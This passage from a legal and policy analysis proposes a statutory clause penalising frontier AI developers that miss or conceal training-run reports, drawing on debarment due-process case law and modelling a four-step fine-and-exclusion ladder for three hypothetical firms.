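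In *Old Dominion Dairy Products, Inc., Appellant, v. Secretary of Defense et al*, Edwards (1980) held that a company has a constitutionally protected interest when the government accuses it of dishonesty and cuts off its government work. Old Dominion had offered to supply milk to two American bases in Japan for about $1.5 million less in total than the competitors that won. Officials turned it down over an accusation it had never heard, although they had five days of negotiations in which to raise it. Edwards held that a company in this position need not get a formal hearing, but should hear the charges as soon as possible and have some chance to answer before it loses contracts. The government suspended Old Dominion after it sued, and Edwards held that the later suspension procedure did not make up for the lost contracts.

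Old Dominion won because the government had accused it of dishonesty, so a drafter can reduce the procedure required by accusing firms of something less serious. If Commerce records only that Developer A has no report on file, the firm probably needs only a warning and a quick way to correct mistakes. If Commerce declares that Developer A concealed a training run, it should provide all the protections in Burger's opinion.

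In an emergency, the government could exclude the firm before hearing its response, but would have to hear it soon afterwards. In *Horne Brothers Inc v. R Laird* (1972), the D.C. Circuit allowed a suspension without a chance to respond for at most one month.

Agencies can lose exclusion cases over procedural errors, so an agency that skips steps to save time may lose more time than it saves. Venable's *D.D.C. Enforces Procedural Requirements for Debarment and Extension of Debarment Period* (2017) describes how a judge overturned a software founder's debarment because the agency had not notified him of every ground for it. According to Inside Government Contracts' *Department of Defense debarment enjoined due to procedural missteps* (2022), another court blocked a debarment by the Defense Logistics Agency, which had refused to meet the contractor in person. In *Atl Inc v. United States* (1984),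 the Federal Circuit kept the Navy from awarding four contracts until the Navy gave a suspended bidder a proper hearing.

An analysis on Mondaq of the September ruling against Anthropic concludes that, because the court treated the missing notice as harmless, suppliers will struggle to overturn an exclusion on procedural grounds alone. Congress could prevent this by providing that an exclusion has no effect until the agency has given notice and considered the reply. Firms might then use trivial defects to delay the penalty, so the rule should apply only if the agency fails to disclose the charges or evidence, or to let the firm respond.

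### Automatic or discretionary?

Under an automatic rule, Commerce would put any firm with an overdue report on a public list, and contracting officers would have to refuse it new awards. No official would have to decide to punish an important supplier, so officials' reluctance to do so would matter less. Officials also could not offer to overlook the missing report in return for something else.

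That second advantage matters because in 2026 officials used both exclusion and export controls to bargain with Anthropic. Frontier developers now know that a discretionary penalty can come with demands unrelated to the original problem.

The case for discretion is that an automatic rule could treat a clerical mistake the same way as a plot to hide a training run. A warning and a short period to file would solve most of this problem, because a firm that had made a mistake would correct it. Judges should keep discretion in cases of concealment, where they have to assess how many people knew and for how long, but the statute should set a maximum penalty.

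Congress also has to decide whether Commerce or the agency buying the AI system makes the finding. The buying agency knows what it would lose without the supplier, so it would hesitate to exclude it. Auriol and Søreide's argument for taking this decision away from purchasing agencies applies well here. Commerce knows whether the report arrived and does not depend as heavily on the firm's products. However, it has little experience of debarment, and its Secretary also controls export licences and model testing, so he could trade a favour in one area for a concession in another. The administrative judge should therefore not answer to him on individual cases. The FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure is weaker on this point because the Secretary may choose the hearing officer.

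The clause should also limit the use of other powers to punish the same offence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the government had designated Anthropic under two laws and "only had to win once". If Congress made the new clause the only way to exclude a firm for not reporting, Developer A would not have to defeat both a supply-chain designation and a debarment over the same missing form. Agencies should still be able to debar a firm that lied to them in a contract bid, because that is a separate wrong.

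### How long, and against whom?

The clause should bar a firm with an overdue report only until it files. If a judge finds that a firm concealed a run, the firm should stay ineligible for as many days as it hid the run, up to a limit such as 180 days.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, though written for dangerous models, has useful wording on how a restriction ends. The Secretary must lift an emergency order once the developer meets the order's stated conditions, and must decide an application within 14 days. The June letter to Anthropic had no such conditions. An exclusion clause could list just three conditions: an accurate report, payment of any fine, and the end of any fixed period.

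Section 8 also binds the developer's affiliates, successors and buyers of its assets, along with anyone who knowingly helps them break an order. An exclusion clause needs to cover a similar group. But the bill defines affiliates only as companies that control one another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this could leave out a subsidiary that Developer A owns directly, so the clause should use a simpler test of ownership or control.

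A clause that excludes too many parties is also risky. The 1960 telegram barred any company in which Thomas or Carmen Gonzalez was a partner or officer. Prosecutors had charged only Thomas, and Burger found Carmen's exclusion arbitrary as well as procedurally unfair. Affiliates should get their own notice and a chance to show that they had no part in the training run. A company that buys a hidden model without knowing its history should be able to clear itself by filing the report.

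For existing contracts, the current debarment rule is a reasonable compromise. It lets work continue but prohibits new orders and extensions, so most of Cloud Firm B's federal business would come up for decision within a year or two. If agencies had to cancel their contracts, the firm would lose $12 billion in annual business, and the agencies would lose access to the computers that hold their data. If existing contracts were unaffected, a developer with a five-year contract could ignore the exclusion.

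Waivers should be public. An agency may have a good reason to keep buying from an excluded developer, such as a military system that would fail without its model, but it should have to name the contract, explain the reason and set an end date. Section 8 would require the Secretary to publish final orders and explain any redactions, and the same rule would work for waivers. A competitor or a critic of the government could then see whether officials had waived the bar for a friendly company but not for others. A waiver should lift only the ineligibility, and the developer should still have to file the report.

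Export restrictions also need a protection for customers. Spencer Fane notes that Commerce imposed and lifted the June controls without notifying the businesses that relied on the models or asking for their views. Because a penalty for concealment punishes past conduct, BIS could usually give customers 30 days to switch to another model.

### Speech and unrelated conditions

A developer that criticises the government and also files late could find it hard to prove why officials punished it. In 1996 the Supreme Court ruled on the case of Keen Umbehr, a Kansas trash hauler whose county commissioners ended his contract after he publicly criticised them. The Court held that the Constitution protects contractors from this kind of retaliation, but left open whether it also protects firms that are only bidding for work.

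Under the approach Judge Lin used in Anthropic's case, a firm must first show that its protected speech was a substantial reason for the penalty. The government can still win by proving that it would have imposed the same penalty anyway. A missing report makes that much easier to prove because it gives the government a lawful reason for the penalty. The best protection against retaliation is to require Commerce to list every firm whose report is overdue, with the dates, so that a firm that has criticized the government can compare its treatment with everyone else's. Congress could also let an excluded firm see the records of other late filers in a confidential court proceeding.

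The Constitution also limits the conditions the government can attach to its money. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal funds to fight HIV/AIDS must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its money paid for, but could not use it to control what the groups said outside the programme. Developer A might argue that a condition about privately funded training similarly reaches beyond the contract.

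That argument would probably fail if the condition only required developers to report facts. In 2006 the Supreme Court upheld the law that cuts funding to universities that exclude military recruiters, reasoning that Congress could have required them to admit recruiters directly. Congress can probably also require a developer to report the size of a training run or the theft of a model's weights, so it can make those reports a condition of federal contracts.

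A requirement to express opinions is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than a requirement to report facts. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they defined and dealt with categories such as hate speech. A developer could make a similar objection to publishing its views on catastrophic risk. The exclusion clause should therefore apply to factual reports, preferably confidential ones. Congress could enforce the more disputed duties with fines, so that a ruling against them would not invalidate the exclusion clause.

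### Should it pay to own up?

Suppose Developer A released a new model without reporting the training run, and six months later its executives consider admitting this. They will compare the cost of confessing with the expected cost of staying silent. For the law to discourage concealment and still encourage confession, the penalty for confessing has to meet this condition:

G < T < p × L

T is the penalty for a voluntary late report. As before, G is the gain from silence, p is the chance of punishment and L is the loss from punishment. If T is below G, a developer can profit by planning to hide the run, release the model and then report late. If T is above p × L, a developer that has already hidden a run does better to keep hiding it.

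The two limits leave room for T only if p × L is greater than G, which is also the condition for deterring the firm from hiding the run. If the chance of being caught is too small, no penalty for confession will satisfy both limits. This is another reason to protect employees who report hidden runs.

Raising L without limit would widen the gap but have side effects. An engineer who thinks a report could cost the company all its foreign sales may avoid putting doubts in writing. Executives may tell fewer people about a run, which would make accidents harder to spot. A very severe penalty might also lower p, because officials would be more reluctant to impose it. It is better to keep the largest penalties for proven concealment and let honest mistakes go unpunished once the firm has corrected them.

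The law should place the duty to report on the company, not on individual managers, because a manager who personally hid a run might be able to refuse to produce information on the ground that it might be self-incriminating. The Supreme Court has long held that a corporation cannot refuse on that ground.

Developers also need to know how officials can use a voluntary admission. A report that reveals a dangerous model may justify emergency action, and no promise of leniency should prevent that. But the clause could bar the Commerce Department from excluding a developer solely because of a voluntary report.

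### A four-step ladder

The clause would start with a small penalty and add more if the firm stays silent. The days below count from when Commerce notifies the firm that it appears to have missed a report and sends its evidence. The daily fine is 0.03 per cent of the firm's annual revenue, or of its average annual spending on AI if that is higher, so 100 days of fines come to 3 per cent, the European maximum.

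| Day | Step | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Notice, with 14 days to file or explain why no report is due | A report or a good explanation |
| 15 | Daily fine | Filing |
| 45 | Commerce lists the report as overdue, after a written reply and a meeting if the firm wants one; no new awards, orders or extensions | Filing, or a published waiver for one contract |
| 90 | A judge rules on whether the firm knowingly hid the run | A fixed period, up to 180 days |

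If the judge finds that the firm hid the run, it pays the daily rate for each day of concealment before the notice, up to 3 per cent. It also stays ineligible for new awards, and cannot export the hidden model, for as many days as it concealed the run. It can still export its other models. Congress would have to make concealment a violation of export law, so that BIS could issue a limited denial order, and settle whether remote access counts as an export.

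Filing within 14 days stops the daily fine and the listing, but not a case against the firm for concealing the run. Otherwise any firm could hide a run until Commerce found it and then file without penalty. A firm that disputes the size of its run should be able to file under protest, without admitting that it owed a report.

The 14 days a firm has to file after notice create a loophole. Suppose Commerce's notice reaches Developer A ten days before the release of its new model. If the firm files immediately, officials' questions delay the release by 30 days and the firm loses the $205 million in profit estimated earlier. It could instead release the model on day 10 and file on day 14. The clause should charge 30 days of fines at once to any firm that releases a model after notice but before filing.

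### Three firms on the ladder

To work out the daily cost of each step, suppose that Developer A's and Cloud Firm B's federal contracts come up for renewal evenly through the year, that any award they miss is lost for a year, and that half of each lost sale would have been profit. Suppose also that the hidden model would earn either firm $5 billion in its first year, with the same share from abroad as its other sales, and that neither firm spends more on AI than it earns.

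| Cost per day | Developer A | Cloud Firm B | Start-up C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily fine | $9 million | $24 million | $120,000 |
| No new federal awards | $0.4 million | $16 million | Nothing |
| No exports of the hidden model | $2 million | $3 million | Nothing |

Developer A complies within the first two weeks. Releasing the model before filing would gain it $205 million but cost $270 million in fines. Waiting until after day 14 without releasing it would cost $9 million a day in fines, on top of the lost sales. The FRONTIER Act's fixed fine would not have the same effect, because 30 days at $1 million a day would come to only $30 million. Even with the larger fine, Developer A would do better to release the model if it thought the chance of having to pay was less than 76 per cent.

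If Developer A refused to file for some other reason, the bar on federal awards at day 45 would do little except show other customers that the report was missing. The finding on day 90 would be much more serious. If the firm had hidden the run for six months before the notice, it would owe $900 million, and the restrictions on exports and federal awards would cost it about $440 million more. The total of about $1.3 billion would deter it from hiding the run if it saw at least a 15 per cent chance of punishment.

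Cloud Firm B also files within 14 days, and would do so even without the percentage fine. Thirteen days without new federal awards would cost it more than the $205 million it could gain. A finding that it had hidden the run for six months would cost it about $5.9 billion, half of it from lost federal business. Agencies would probably grant it many waivers, though. If they waived the bar for 90% of its awards, the six-month bar would still cost it about $300 million, but the firm might then gamble on not being caught.

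On the same figures, if the chance of punishment is one in four, Developer A's expected loss from hiding the run is about $336 million, so the penalty for confessing has to be between $205 million and that amount. A fine of 1 per cent of annual revenue, or $300 million, would work. It would also work for Cloud Firm B, which would pay $800 million to avoid an expected loss of about $1.5 billion. But if the chance of punishment were only one in ten, Developer A's expected loss would be $134 million, and it would neither report on time nor confess.

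Start-up C could stay silent through all four steps. By day 90 it would owe $9 million in daily fines, and a finding of concealment could add as much as $12 million more. It has $50 million in the bank and may believe that releasing its model will attract new investors. The bar on federal awards would cost it nothing, and neither would the export restriction unless it employed foreign engineers on the model. It would probably not confess, because confessing would cost $4 million under the 1 per cent rule, while staying silent has an expected loss of $3 million.

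Only a court order would reliably reach Start-up C. The Attorney General could ask a judge on day 15, instead of waiting for the ladder to finish, to order the firm to file the report and hold back the model until it did. Executives who ignored the order would be in contempt. Under federal court rules, an injunction also binds anyone who receives notice of it and knowingly helps the firm break it. Start-up C rents its chips from a commercial cloud, so the government could send the cloud provider a copy of the order. The provider would then risk contempt itself if it kept running the model for the firm's customers.
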